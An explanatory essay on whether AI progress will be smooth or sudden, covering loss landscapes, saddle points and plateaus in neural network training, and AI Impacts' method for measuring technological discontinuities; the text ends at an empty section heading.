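# Smooth or sudden AI progress: search landscapes, local minima and overhangs

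## What smooth and sudden progress mean

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is smooth when each new system improves a little on the one before it, and sudden when a single advance brings as much improvement as years of earlier work. Researchers disagree about which pattern will hold as AI matches and then passes human ability in more kinds of work. Some of the disagreement is about history, in which most technologies improved gradually but a few improved suddenly. The rest is about how AI systems are made. Engineers run an automatic search on a great deal of computing hardware and keep what it finds, rather than writing out a modern system's behaviour line by line. The pace of improvement therefore depends partly on the shape of the space being searched. It may also depend on computing hardware that has already built up and that a new system could use at once (a hardware overhang),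 or on abilities that existing models have but nobody has yet put to use (a capability overhang).

### Search over a landscape

Optimisation means searching many candidates for one that scores well. *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* (Read the Sequences) describes the strength of such a process as its ability to "hit small targets in a large search space". In the essay's example, a car's parts put together at random would almost certainly not roll, let alone carry anyone. Natural selection and human engineers both find arrangements this rare, but by very different methods.

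The search space is the set of all candidates that a search could pick. For a neural network, the kind of program behind nearly all current AI, the candidates are settings of its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how the network turns an input into an output. If every candidate gets a score, and the score is treated as height, the space becomes a landscape. In training, the score is the loss, which measures how wrong the model's outputs are, so lower is better. The textbook chapter *Optimization and Deep Learning*, from Dive into Deep Learning, notes that this direction is only a convention, since flipping the sign of the score turns a search for the lowest valley into a search for the highest peak.

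With only two weights, anyone can draw the landscape as hilly country. One weight runs east to west, the other north to south, and the height of the ground is the loss. Training drops a walker at a random spot in thick fog. The walker feels the slope underfoot, takes a small step in the steepest downhill direction, and repeats. This is gradient descent, and for each weight the rule is

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope,

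where the learning rate sets the length of the step. The rule uses only the slope at the current spot.

That limitation can trap a search. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of the curve x·cos(πx) between −1 and 2, which has a shallow dip to about −0.18 near x = −0.27 and a deep one to about −1.05 near x = 1.09. A search that starts left of x = 0.27 and moves downhill in small steps ends in the shallow dip. Every small move from there raises the loss, even though the curve is much lower a short distance away. Such a point is called a local minimum, and the lowest point on the whole curve is the global minimum.

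A saddle point also has zero slope, but it has a way down. On the surface x² − y², the ground at the origin rises to the east and west and falls to the north and south, like a mountain pass. Suppose a walker starts at x = 1 and y = 0.001 with a learning rate of 0.1. Each step multiplies x by 0.8 and y by 1.2. The loss falls from 1 to about 0.01 in the first ten steps, by only 0.02 over the next fifteen, and then by more than 1 over the thirteen after that. The middle stretch is a plateau, a period of search in which the score hardly changes. The late drop happens because y starts tiny and grows by a fifth at every step until it is large enough to affect the loss noticeably. The rule stays the same throughout, and the surface has no cliff.

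Plateaus have other causes too. The ground may be almost level, as on the curve tanh(x) at x = 4, where the slope is only 0.0013 and a walker barely moves. The steps may also be too long for the terrain. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained language models of 93 million and 170 million weights and raised the learning rate, which sets the step length, to its full value within 16 steps, far faster than usual. The loss stalled near the end of that ramp at every learning rate they tried. Early in training the landscape curved steeply, and a step that is too long for a narrow valley lands on the opposite wall. Once training reached flatter ground, the same learning rate did no harm. A plateau can therefore come from the search method as well as the landscape, and in this case a slower ramp avoids it.

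The hill picture provides useful vocabulary but poor intuition about real networks, which have millions of weights or far more. Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, reviewed results on random landscapes in which the ratio of saddle points to local minima grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Low-dimensional pictures can hide these saddle points. Böttcher and Wheeler (2022), in *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions*, built an artificial saddle with 1,000 rising directions and several hundred falling ones, then cut 10,000 random two-dimensional slices through it. Only about 0.5% of the slices looked like a saddle. A random slice blends all the directions together, and where rising ones predominate, it usually looks like the bottom of a bowl. They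 also found that random slices made a trained image classifier with 855,770 weights appear to be at a minimum, although some directions still led down.

### One run, many models, wide use

Training is only one of the places where progress can be smooth or sudden. AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technologies for clues about AI, separates three uses of computation in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work). Developers use computation to search for designs, to train a particular system, and to run the system once it exists. Each use goes with a process that has its own pace:

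- A training run changes the weights of one network, and its curve shows loss against training steps.
- The succession of models and designs is the work of a whole field over years, and each point on its curve is a finished system.
- Deployment is the spread of a finished system onto hardware and into people's work. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, divides this end of the process further, with the language model as the invention, an AI code editor as a product built on it, and people making simple apps with AI as early adoption.

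Progress can be smooth in one of these and sudden in another. For example, a laboratory might train one model a year, and the loss in every run might plateau for weeks before dropping sharply. Customers see only the finished models, whose scores may still rise by the same amount each year. Conversely, the loss might fall gradually in every run, but progress between models would be sudden if the laboratory switched one year to a new design whose final loss was far lower than any predecessor's.

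How fast an AI system spreads does not depend only on how good it is. An excellent system may spread slowly because firms have to reorganise before they can use it, while a barely improved one may reach a million machines overnight. AI Impacts gives the example of a new audio player that is copied rapidly, but listeners notice little because each copy replaces a player that was only slightly worse. The group concludes that easy copying may amplify a jump that has already happened, but finds it hard to see how copying could create one. Those who worry about a hardware overhang dispute this, since idle machines could let many copies of a new system start work at once.

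### Measuring a jump

"Sudden" needs a number before anyone can check it against evidence. AI Impacts speaks of a discontinuity when one advance pushes a metric substantially above what past progress would have led people to expect, and measures its size in years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out the steps. The researchers choose a metric, decide whether its past looks linear or exponential, and work out the past rate. They convert the new gain into years at that rate, then subtract the years that actually passed. For a linear trend:

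surplus = (new value − old value) ÷ past gain per year − years elapsed.

If a metric rises by 5 points a year and then gains 30 points in one year, that gain would have taken six years at the earlier rate, so the surplus is five years. In the group's illustration, a quantity that had been growing by two units a year goes from 600 to 800 in five years. This is 100 years of growth at the earlier rate, which makes a surplus of 95 years.

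An exponential trend multiplies by a fixed factor in each period, so the sum uses doublings:

surplus = doubling time × log₂(new value ÷ old value) − time elapsed.

Suppose a quantity normally doubles every four months, but then grows eightfold in four months. Eightfold growth is three doublings, which would normally take twelve months, so the quantity is now eight months, or two doublings, ahead of its trend.

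AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it is at least ten years and large if it is at least a hundred. It calls a discontinuity robust only when a researcher judged that the new point clearly broke with an established trend, since a stray point in sparse or noisy data is weak evidence. Because the measure subtracts the time that has passed from the years of expected progress, a field that stands still for a century and then makes the whole century's expected progress in a day has a surplus of zero, even though the progress was sudden.

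Whether progress counts as sudden can depend on the metric. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the first transatlantic telegraph cable, from 1858, which took 16 hours to carry a 98-word message. Ships took more than a week, so the cable was a huge improvement for short messages, but a ship was still faster for texts of more than about 1,400 words. With nuclear weapons, explosive power relative to TNT jumped to about 4,500 in 1945, after rising from about 0.5 to 2 over a thousand years, but the cost of a given amount of destruction did not clearly fall.

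The choice of fitted trend matters as much. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was far larger than any other ship of its time. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* puts it 416 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of British warships. The warship data also fit a hyperbola, a curve that steepens until it reaches infinity at a finite date, here about 1869. The *Great Eastern* was 11 years ahead of that curve, the most that a ship of any size launched in 1858 could have been. The choice of trend can matter even when all the trends are linear. For land speed records, AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years when it fitted a single linear trend, but jumps of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years when it fitted several.

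The choice of scale can also change how sudden progress looks. Nuño Sempere, in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, examined the record time for circling the Earth. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 cut the record by 31 hours, when it had been falling by about 6 hours a year, which put the flight one year ahead of the trend. Measured in halvings of the record instead of hours, the same flight was 27.5 years ahead. The trend in hours is flawed because it would soon have predicted negative journey times.

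Whether a threshold of ten years is useful depends on how fast a field moves. It suits ships and bridges, but where the measured quantity doubles every four months, ten years is thirty doublings, a factor of about a billion, and hardly any conceivable advance would qualify. The eightfold gain in the example above would astonish people who work in such a field, yet its surplus is only eight months. For AI, it therefore makes sense to report a surplus in doublings as well as in years. The spacing of the data matters for a similar reason, since someone who checks that field once a year sees an eightfold jump each time, even when progress stays on trend.

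### Continuous and fast

A curve without jumps can still be very steep. The blog Astral Codex Ten compares it to the face of Mount Everest, where any two points a millimetre apart are at nearly the same height but the slope is still dangerously steep to ski down. The comparison comes from its review of a January 2023 forecast by Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Davidson modelled AI that gradually speeds up AI research, with no single decisive insight. He estimated that it would take about three years to go from AI able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI able to do all of them. People had called this kind of scenario a "slow takeoff". The blog points out that the gradual curve lies above the sudden one at every date, because weaker AI has already been accelerating research.

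AI Impacts distinguishes between discontinuities and fast growth in such feedback loops. If each generation of AI helps to build the next one slightly faster, growth could become so quick that people would experience it as a discontinuity, even if no single step was one. Even ordinary exponential growth can outpace lawmaking. A quantity that doubles every four months grows 64-fold in two years, which is how long a law might take to pass. The *Great Eastern*, by contrast, was a discontinuity without fast growth. It was an enormous jump in ship size, but about forty years passed before anyone built a longer ship.

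If AI progress is continuous, weaker systems come first, and developers and governments have a chance to notice faults while the damage is still limited. The speed of progress determines how long they then have to act. A true discontinuity could skip the weaker systems altogether, so precautions would have to be ready before anyone had seen the danger. AI Impacts argues that two much-discussed scenarios probably require a large discontinuity: one in which a single party gains a decisive advantage over everyone else, and one in which everything depends on a single moment of deployment. Planning for either scenario makes sense only to the extent that such a discontinuity is likely.

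Even a perfectly regular trend gives less warning than it seems to. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, grants that people can often successfully extend a steady line by another year or two. It is harder to know which height on the line corresponds to which event in the world. If a test score climbs by two points a month, anyone can work out when it will reach 90, but the trend doesn't show whether a system that scores 90 can replace a programmer or run a laboratory.

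## Why training rarely gets stuck in bad local minima

Gradient descent follows the slope downhill, so it could get stuck in the first dip it meets. Experience in the late 1980s and early 1990s fit this worry, as researchers mostly worked with small networks and training was unreliable. According to *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues, 2014), multilayer networks earned a reputation for being "finicky and unreliable", which helped push the field towards methods with a convex loss. A convex loss is shaped like a single bowl, so any local minimum is also the global one. Theory also seemed to support the worry. Blum and Rivest had proved by 1992 that training even a very simple network is NP-hard, which means that probably no algorithm can do it quickly in every case. *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (Kawaguchi, 2016) says such concerns played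 a major role in shrinking the field.

Larger networks have much less trouble with bad local minima. Choromanska and colleagues report that researchers who trained the same network several times from different random starts kept getting very similar performance, even though the landscape had many local minima. Part of the explanation is that a point is a local minimum only if no small step in any direction lowers the loss, which is harder to satisfy when there are many directions.

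### Counting the ways down

A critical point is a spot where the slope of the loss is zero in every direction. Whether it is a local minimum depends on the curvature, which is the rate at which the slope changes as the weights change. For N weights, an N × N symmetric table called the Hessian matrix describes the curvature. Its N eigenvalues give the curvature along N perpendicular directions. If all of them are positive, the loss rises in every direction and the point is a local minimum. If any are negative, the loss falls along the corresponding directions.

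If the surface were equally likely to curve up or down along each weight's axis, independently of the others, one in 1,024 critical points would be a minimum in a network with ten weights. That estimate is far too high because weights interact. For example, the surface x² + y² − 3xy rises from the origin along both axes but falls along the diagonal x = y. The more weights there are, the more such combinations could lead down.

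The standard random model for a symmetric matrix is the Gaussian orthogonal ensemble, which fills the table with independent draws from a bell curve. Dean and Majumdar (2008), in *Extreme Value Statistics of Eigenvalues of Gaussian Random Matrices*, showed that for large N the chance of all N eigenvalues being positive falls roughly as

exp(−(ln 3 / 4) × N²) ≈ exp(−0.275 N²).

An analogy with physics explains the square. The eigenvalues follow the same mathematics as electric charges on a line, which repel each other while an outside force pulls each one towards zero. Normally about half are on each side of zero. Pushing them all onto the positive side takes energy for every pair of charges, and the number of pairs grows as N². The probability that all the eigenvalues are positive falls exponentially with that energy.

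| Number of weights | Coin tosses | exp(−0.275 N²) | Exact chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 7 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 960 | 1 in 7,100 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 850 billion | 1 in 44 trillion |

The exact figures come from *On the probability that all eigenvalues of Gaussian, Wishart, and double Wishart* (Chiani, 2015). For ten weights, the simple formula gives roughly one in a trillion, which is still about fifty times too high. Dean and Majumdar had already warned of significant corrections that grow with N in *Large Deviations of Extreme Eigenvalues of Random Matrices*.

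### Why the count is only suggestive

These numbers describe a matrix drawn at random, which a real Hessian is not, and the calculation fails even for random landscapes. Bray and Dean (2006), in *The statistics of critical points of Gaussian fields on large-dimensional spaces*, studied hilly surfaces generated at random in N dimensions. At a critical point on such a surface, the eigenvalues keep their usual spread but can all shift up or down together, which is far more likely than squeezing them. Their formulas imply that minima make up about e^(−N) of all critical points when N is large. For ten weights that would be around 1 in 22,000, compared with 1 in 44 trillion for the random matrix.

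Although only a fraction e^(−N) of critical points are minima, a landscape still has plenty of minima unless it covers only a small region, because it has exponentially many critical points. The height of the minima matters more for training than their number. High on the surface, the eigenvalues shift towards the negative side, and most critical points have many directions that lead down. Lower down, the eigenvalues shift towards the positive side, and below a certain height nearly all critical points are minima. So a search that stops high on such a surface is almost certainly at a saddle point, and one that stops at a true minimum is probably already low.

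Dauphin and colleagues tested whether neural networks follow this pattern. They trained a network with one hidden layer between input and output on shrunken versions of two standard image collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10. To find critical points, where the slope is zero, they used Newton's method, which is drawn to saddle points as well as minima. At each point they recorded the error and the share of directions in which the loss curved downwards. This share rose with the error, as the theory of random landscapes predicts. However, the eigenvalues, which measure curvature, did not have the predicted spread. Many were close to zero, so the loss around these points was nearly flat in many directions. The test covered only a very small network.

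### The spin-glass model

Choromanska and colleagues tried to derive the pattern from the structure of a network instead of borrowing it from random surfaces. Their network consists of ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. The output of such a network is a sum over all the paths from input to output. Each path contributes an input value multiplied by every weight along the way, provided that all its units are switched on. After several simplifications, the loss takes the form

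loss = constant × sum of (random number × w₁ × w₂ × … × w_H),

where H is the number of layers, the sum runs over all ordered choices of H weights, and the average squared weight is fixed. Physicists already knew this expression as the energy of a spherical spin glass, a model of a magnet whose atoms point in irregular directions.

They had also worked out its landscape. The lowest critical points lie in a band that starts at the global minimum, and the number of local minima above the band falls exponentially as the network grows. Choromanska and colleagues conjectured that ordinary training ends somewhere in this band. Their experiments were consistent with this. Small networks had a real chance of ending in a poor minimum, and the chance shrank quickly with size, which would explain why researchers in the 1980s had so much trouble. Finding the global minimum gets harder as the network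 grows, but Choromanska and colleagues argued that this hardly matters in practice, because the lowest training loss often comes from memorising quirks of the training data.

The simplifications are severe. The model treats the inputs on different paths as independent, although many paths start from the same input. It also switches paths on and off at random, regardless of the data. Kawaguchi points out that under the full set of assumptions, the correct answers drop out of the formula, so the modelled loss is the same whatever the network is supposed to learn. In *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*, Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2020) extended the analysis beyond ReLU units and still called the original assumptions "very strong". According to *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023), more recent work has stopped deriving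 explicit links to spin glasses and instead uses spin glasses as toy landscapes for studying gradient descent. I give the experiments more weight than the derivation.

### Linear networks

Kawaguchi used a different unrealistic simplification, the linear network, and got an actual proof. Each layer of a linear network only multiplies its input by a matrix. The network can therefore only compute a linear function, however many layers it has, but its loss is still not a simple bowl.

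The smallest example has two weights, a and b, and multiplies its input by ab. If the correct answer for an input of 1 is 1, the loss is (1 − ab)². The slope is zero along the curve ab = 1, where the loss is zero, and at the origin, where the loss is 1. Raising a and b together from the origin lowers the loss, so the origin is a saddle point and the landscape has no bad local minimum.

Kawaguchi proved the same result for linear networks of any depth and any layer widths, assuming squared error as the loss and mild conditions on the data. Every local minimum is global, and every other critical point is a saddle point. *Depth Creates No Bad Local Minima* (2017) gave a simpler proof by matching each local minimum of a deep linear network to one of a shallow network. *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (2017) extended the result, under certain conditions, to any convex loss without sharp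 corners, but the result can fail when the loss has them.

Depth does make some saddle points harder to escape, and these can slow a search for a long time even though they aren't minima. With three weights the loss is (1 − abc)², and at the origin the curvature is zero in every direction. The loss still falls if all three weights grow together, but very slowly at first. When every weight is 0.1, the loss has fallen only from 1 to 0.998, compared with 0.980 in the two-weight network. Kawaguchi proved that saddle points with no direction of downward curvature appear once a linear network has at least two hidden layers.

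Nobody uses linear networks for difficult tasks, though. Kawaguchi also proved a version for ReLU networks, but only by keeping the assumption that paths switch on at random, independently of the data and the weights. Averaging over the random switches turns the network back into a linear one, so we can conclude little about real networks from the second theorem.

### How extra weights remove traps

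Large networks also have fewer traps for a more direct reason, which doesn't depend on random switches. Suppose a small network is stuck in a local minimum, and we enlarge it by copying one of its units. The two copies receive the same input weights and share the original output weight between them. The larger network computes the same function however the copies divide that weight, so it has a line of critical points with the same loss as the old minimum. But the copies' weights can now change separately, letting them respond to different features of the input, and this usually allows the loss to fall further. *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues, 2025) reports, in its review of earlier work, that splitting a unit typically turns a local minimum into a line of saddle points.

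It does not always work. Martinelli and colleagues trained networks with one to five hidden units on a two-input problem. When the units had no bias (an adjustable constant added to a unit's input), between 10% and 30% of runs ended on a stretch of such a line that was still a trap. Adding biases removed nearly all of these stretches.

A network with enough units can have no bad local minima. Suppose a network has 1,000 hidden units and is trained on 1,000 examples, and no unit's pattern of responses to the examples is a weighted sum of the others' patterns. Then some choice of output weights fits all 1,000 answers exactly. With the hidden units fixed, squared error is a bowl-shaped function of the output weights, so whenever the fit is imperfect, adjusting those weights can reduce the loss. Martinelli and colleagues cite proofs that, under general conditions, extremely wide networks have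 no local minima with higher loss than the global minimum. These guarantees require a very large number of units relative to the amount of data, but large language models usually train on many more words than they have weights, so this argument does not cover them.

Extra weights also join solutions that would otherwise be separate. In the two-weight network above, a = b = 1 and a = b = −1 both give zero loss, but any path between them passes through a point where a or b is zero and the loss is 1. With a second hidden unit, the network multiplies its input by a₁b₁ + a₂b₂. If a₁ = b₁ = cos θ and a₂ = b₂ = sin θ, this sum is 1 for every angle θ, so turning θ from 0 to 180 degrees moves from one solution to the other while the loss stays at zero.

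In 2018 two research groups, led by Timur Garipov and Felix Draxler, found something similar in realistic image classifiers trained separately from different random starts. The loss rose to a high ridge on the straight line between two trained networks, but both groups found curved paths around the ridge where the loss stayed nearly as low as at the ends. Garipov's group needed only a single bend. They kept the two networks fixed and trained the bend's position to lower the average loss along the path. This result, called mode connectivity, suggests that valleys that look separate in a two-dimensional picture are often parts of one connected low region. However, both groups deliberately searched for these paths, and nothing makes ordinary training follow them.

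### Where bad minima do exist

These arguments don't rule out bad local minima, and some networks certainly have them. In 2018 Itay Safran and Ohad Shamir studied a simple kind of ReLU network with one hidden layer. They used one network to generate the correct answers and trained a second network of the same size to reproduce them. This setup guarantees that a perfect solution exists, but they proved, with computer assistance, that for networks of 6 to 20 units the landscape also contains local minima with a higher loss. In their experiments training often ended in one of these minima, and did so more often as both networks grew. Giving the second network a few more units than the task required made this much rarer. This result fits the splitting argument, but it qualifies the claim that large networks are safe, because what helps is a network's size relative to the task.

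The hardness result from 1992 also still stands, but it concerns the worst case, so the hard instances may be ones that nobody meets in practice. It also concerns finding the best possible weights, when good weights are usually enough. The weights that best fit the training data may not even give the best network. Maleknia and Sato (2026), in *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons*, studied tiny networks trained on answers with random noise added. They proved that the weights that reproduce the true, noise-free function are almost never a critical point of the training loss, so training generally cannot come to rest there. In their account, training passes saddle points, including some near the true function, before settling on a solution that also fits the noise.

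Some apparent minima are not minima at all. Martinelli and colleagues found long channels in which the loss keeps falling extremely slowly while some of the weights grow without limit. Two hidden units come to have almost the same input weights, and their output weights grow in opposite directions. Such a pair measures a difference between two nearly equal quantities. For a unit with response σ(x), the combination

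500 × σ(x + 0.001) − 500 × σ(x − 0.001)

is very close to the slope of σ at x. To get the slope exactly, the gap would have to shrink to zero and the output weights would have to become infinite. The network is heading for a useful new kind of unit that it can only reach at infinity.

Training from ordinary random starts entered these channels with substantial probability on every dataset tested, and more often when the function to be learned was rough. Such a run appears to end at a flat local minimum unless it is inspected closely. But the losses were about as low as at ordinary minima, so the channels don't seem to be bad places to finish. The networks were small, with up to three hidden layers, and it is an open question how common the channels are in large language models.

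### Lucky escapes and sudden progress

If training often got stuck in local minima of very different depths, a lab could get a far better model from the same design and data just by starting a run from a lucky point. Repeated runs would then end with widely varying losses, but they didn't in the larger networks that researchers compared. Sudden progress is therefore unlikely to come from avoiding a bad minimum by luck, although the direct evidence comes mostly from networks much smaller than today's leading models.

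Similar results across runs do not show that the results are good, however, because every run might stop at the same loss, well above the global minimum. The global minimum is also only the best setting of the weights for one architecture, one dataset and one loss function, and changing any of these changes the landscape.

A linear network makes the difference clear. Give it two inputs, each 0 or 1, plus a constant, and ask it to output 1 when exactly one of the two is 1, and 0 otherwise. By Kawaguchi's theorem it has no bad local minima. Training from almost any random start should approach the same best answer, which is to output 0.5 every time, with a mean squared error of 0.25. No amount of luck or extra training improves on that. Two ReLU units in a hidden layer are enough to bring the error to zero:

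output = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 × ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

The linear runs gave perfectly consistent results, with no sign that a small design change could remove the whole error. Training can be smooth and repeatable even when a new architecture or better data could bring a large jump. How often such improvements turn up depends on how researchers search over designs, and that search, like evolution, may have local optima.

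## Plateaus and sudden drops within a training run

Even if every run ends at about the same loss, the loss within a run may barely change for thousands of steps and then drop sharply. In the cases researchers can solve exactly, the delay comes from a saddle point, like the mountain pass in the first section, where the downhill movement started tiny and grew by a fixed factor at every step.

### A plateau worked out exactly

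Take the two-weight network from the previous section, which multiplies its input by a and then by b. Suppose the correct answer is s times the input, so that the loss is ½(s − ab)². Gradient descent with very small steps changes the weights at the rates

da/dt = b(s − ab)/τ and db/dt = a(s − ab)/τ,

where τ is a unit of time that depends on the learning rate. Each weight moves at a speed proportional to the other, so two tiny weights both move slowly. If they start equal, their product u = ab follows

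du/dt = 2u(s − u)/τ.

While u is far below s, the bracket is nearly constant and u grows exponentially, by a factor of e^(2s) in every τ. The loss hardly responds at first, because a tenfold gain from 0.001 to 0.01 still leaves u far from s. A later tenfold gain covers most of the distance. As u approaches s, the bracket shrinks and growth stops. Starting from u₀, the product reaches half its final value at

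t = (τ/2s) × ln(s/u₀ − 1).

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, found exact formulas of this kind for linear networks with many weights. These networks also show long plateaus followed by rapid drops. With suitable starting weights, the task splits into independent features, each pairing a pattern of inputs with a pattern of outputs. A feature's strength s is how much of the correlation between inputs and outputs it accounts for. If a network is learning which living things have which properties, the split between plants and animals is a strong feature because it affects many properties at once, while the difference between two kinds of finch is a weak one. Such networks learn the features one by one, strongest first (*Neural networks*, 2023).

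| Strength s | Start u₀ | 10% learned | Half learned | 90% learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.97τ | 1.33τ | 1.70τ |
| 1 | 0.001 | 2.35τ | 3.45τ | 4.55τ |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 2.12τ | 2.49τ | 2.85τ |
| 1 | 0.000001 | 5.81τ | 6.91τ | 8.01τ |

Making the starting value a thousand times smaller doubles the wait for the weaker feature, but its rise from 10% to 90% still takes 2.20τ. The stronger feature's rise takes 0.73τ from either starting value. So a smaller starting value makes the drop look more sudden only because the plateau before it is longer.

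When one network learns both features from the smaller starting value, the total loss begins at 5.00 and is still 4.98 after 1.5τ. It drops to 0.51 by 3τ, then barely changes, falling only to 0.48 by 5τ, and is almost zero by 9τ. The loss curve therefore has two plateaus and two drops, although both features grow smoothly from the first step.

### How long the first plateau lasts

The wait gets much longer when more layers start small. In a chain of r small weights that all equal w, each one's slope is proportional to the product of the others, so near zero

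dw/dt ≈ Γ × w^(r−1),

where Γ measures how strongly the correct answers correlate with the inputs. The table gives the time that w needs to reach 0.1, in units of 1/Γ.

| Small layers | Start at 0.01 | Start at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.099 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 90 | 990 |
| 4 | 4,950 | 499,950 |

In *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, Rawal and DeWeese (2026) proved that the same scaling holds in deep networks with smooth nonlinear units. The scaling depends only on the number of layers that start small. Width, total depth and the choice of unit change the escape time by no more than a constant factor. They fitted that constant at one starting scale and used it to predict escape times at others, including for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The predictions also held under ordinary gradient descent with small random batches of data.

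Γ can be small even when the target has strong parts, because the parts can pull the weights in opposite directions and cancel out. In one comparison, predictions based on Γ were off by 0.8% on average. Three cruder measures, which ignored this cancellation, were off by 38% to 49%.

The theory covers only the first escape, and only in fully connected networks with a single output. It also assumes that the weights in the first layers start unusually small. Training that starts from larger weights may never come close to this saddle.

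### From one saddle to the next

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, build on the copying of units described in the previous section to offer an explanation of why one plateau often follows another. The best weights for a narrow network are also a resting point for a wider one, usually a saddle point, if the extra units are copies or have zero weights. Two units with identical weights receive identical updates, so they stay identical and the wide network keeps behaving like a narrow one. It can stop doing so only if the units differ at least slightly.

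A run can then proceed in stages. It starts near zero, where the network in effect has no units. One unit's worth of structure grows, and the loss drops to about the best value a one-unit network could reach. The loss stays there until a second unit's worth of structure has grown, and so on. In a ReLU network, each stage adds a kink to the function. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, the corresponding unit is an attention head, a component that fetches information from other positions in the text.

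Zhang and colleagues found two reasons why the stages can separate. In linear networks, they separate because stronger features in the data grow faster, as in the first table. In a simplified form of attention, they separate because the heads start at different random values and growth resembles dv/dt = v², which turns a small lead into a large one. If two heads start at 0.010 and 0.009, then by time 99 the first has reached 1 and the second only 0.08.

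This difference leads to predictions that they confirmed in simulations. Adding heads shortened the plateaus in simplified attention, because the leading heads start closer together when there are more random draws. Adding units to a linear network had little effect. When all the features had equal strength, the linear network lost every plateau except the first, while the attention model kept its plateaus, though they were shorter. Larger random starting weights shortened the plateaus in both models.

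So far, mathematicians have proved only parts of this picture. The results on resting points and on identical units staying identical apply to deep networks in general, including those with standard attention. The account of how training moves between saddles covers two-layer networks and partly rests on heuristic arguments. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) proves that the best direction out of the first saddle is biased towards simple structure in the deeper layers, and suggests that further saddles follow. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (Kumar and Haupt, 2025) proves that training lingers near certain later saddles if it starts close enough to them. Kumar and Haupt say that proving the whole sequence is an open problem, especially for deeper networks.

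Saddle-to-saddle training remains a conjecture for large transformers. Zhang and colleagues note that large random starting weights generally prevent it, and that networks of tanh units probably lack it even when their starting weights are small. Maleknia and Sato still describe the causes of plateaus in general as unclear.

### Targets that cause long plateaus

Even with a well-chosen initialization, some target functions give gradient descent very little signal at first. Suppose the target depends on only one direction in an input with d coordinates. A random starting direction overlaps with the correct one by only about 1/√d, or 0.01 when d is 10,000. The strength of the gradient towards the correct direction then depends on the shape of the target function.

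In 2021 Gérard Ben Arous, Reza Gheissari and Aukosh Jagannath described this dependence with the information exponent, k. For bell-curve inputs, k is the degree of the target's simplest component. If z is the input's coordinate along the correct direction, the target z has k = 1, z² − 1 has k = 2 and z³ − 3z has k = 3. At an overlap of m, the pull is proportional to m^(k−1), so the overlap follows the same equation as a chain of k small weights, starting from 1/√d. When k is 3 or more, noise from individual examples also forces a smaller learning rate, and the search takes about d^(k−1) steps in total. With d = 10,000 and constant factors ignored, it takes about 10,000 steps for k = 1, 92,000 for k = 2 and 100 million for k = 3. When k is 2 or more, nearly all of those steps come before the overlap is noticeable, and the descent afterwards is fast.

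Sparse parity is the standard extreme case. Each input is a list of d values, all +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of k of them. The network has to learn which k matter. Flipping any one of these flips the answer, so when k = 4, someone who knows only three of the relevant values still can't guess better than chance. With d = 100, there are about 3.9 million possible sets of four.

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, compared this target with a staircase:

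- parity: z₁z₂z₃z₄
- staircase: z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄

Both targets depend on the same four values. On the staircase, the network can find z₁ without the other three, which then makes z₂ easy to find, and so on. On the parity target, it has to find all four together. At the start, the slope for a relevant value is on the order of d^(−3/2), or 0.001 when d is 100, compared with 0.00001 for an irrelevant one.

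Their measure of difficulty is the leap. When the target is written as a sum of products, the leap is the largest number of new values that any one product adds, with the products ordered to keep that number as small as possible. It is 1 for the staircase and 4 for the parity. A target with leap k should take about d^(k−1) steps, where d is the number of inputs, or about d steps when k is 1. With 100 inputs, that is roughly 100 steps for the staircase and a million for the parity. Doubling the number of inputs doubles the first figure and multiplies the second by eight.

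In one experiment, Abbe and colleagues trained a network with 100 inputs on a sum of four products whose successive leaps were 1, 4, 4 and 5. The error fell in separate drops, with long plateaus before the larger leaps. They proved a version of the law for two-layer networks on bell-curve inputs, under a modified training procedure and for a restricted class of targets. The general law is their conjecture, and it assumes independent inputs, a target that depends on only a few of them, and a fresh example at every step. There is no simple way to determine the leap of English text.

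Intermediate steps in the data can greatly shorten training. The product of eight values has a leap of 8, so with 100 inputs it would take about 10¹⁴ training steps to learn. If the target also includes the product of the first four values, the leap falls to 4 and the estimate to about a million steps. A developer who added such an intermediate term would see the task go from infeasible to feasible between one run and the next, with the same network and hardware.

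The search method matters too, and the million-step plateau comes from using gradient descent. Parity becomes a set of linear equations if +1 and −1 are rewritten as 0 and 1 and the sums wrap around at 2. Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving such equations, can then find the relevant values from slightly more than 100 error-free examples.

### Progress while the loss is flat

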